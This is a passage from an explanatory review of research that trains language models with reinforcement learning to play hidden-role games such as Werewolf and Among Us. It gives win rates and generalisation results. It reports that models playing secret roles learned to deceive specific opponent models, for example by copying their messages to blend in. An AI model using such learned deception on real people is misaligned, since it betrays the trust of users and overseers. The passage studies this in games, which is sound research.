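|---|---|---|
| Majority | 44.4% → 61.1% | 40.8% → 57.2% |
| Secret minority | 51.9% → 74.4% | 37.5% → 37.5% |

The majority's gain carried over almost in full to the new opponent, while the minority's disappeared. Averaged over both sides, the gain fell from 19.6 points against the training opponent to 8.2 against the new one. The secret players had apparently learned what Gemma-3-27B would believe. One trick was to repeat an opponent's message nearly word for word to blend in.

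The majority had learned to work together. Seers revealed what they knew more often, and the other villagers followed. In 37 of 60 Werewolf games, every villager voted for the same wolf on the first day, up from 15 before reinforcement learning, and the village won 36 of those 37. This coordination works against wolves who don't interfere, but it can be quite mechanical. In one game, the seer complained that two players were targeting Shirley, and the other three villagers, including Shirley, copied the complaint. The trained model played every member of its team in these tests, so they don't show whether it would cooperate as well with unfamiliar teammates, or whether a wolf posing as the seer could mislead the whole village.

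Testing against a wider range of opponents gives better evidence. Zhang and colleagues tested their trained Werewolf team against nine models, and its win rate ranged from 72% against Kimi-K2.5 to 96% against Qwen3-4B. They didn't test the untrained team against the same nine, so the size of the improvement is unknown, but it is probably large because the team won only about 10% of its games at the start of training. People who reviewed complete games gave the team an average rating for strategic correctness of 1.21 out of 5 before training and 2.38 after. The later rating is still low for a team that wins so often, which suggests that many of its wins didn't require good reasoning. The paper also mentions a "scalable evaluator" that overlaps with one of the opponent models, so a language model may have supplied some of the ratings.

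An opponent that adapts is a harder test than a fixed one. Sarkar and colleagues repeatedly trained new impostors to beat the crewmates and new crewmates to beat those impostors. The crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56%, so they had learned more than a trick that an impostor could easily learn to defeat. However, the impostors came from the same small model, and a stronger model might find weaknesses they missed.

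General skill should also show up in other kinds of games. He et al. entered Qwen3-4B in a tournament of 17 competitive games against nine other models, and reinforcement learning raised its rating by 42 points. The improvement came from the hidden-role games. The model's results did not change significantly in bluffing games or in simple games where players move simultaneously.
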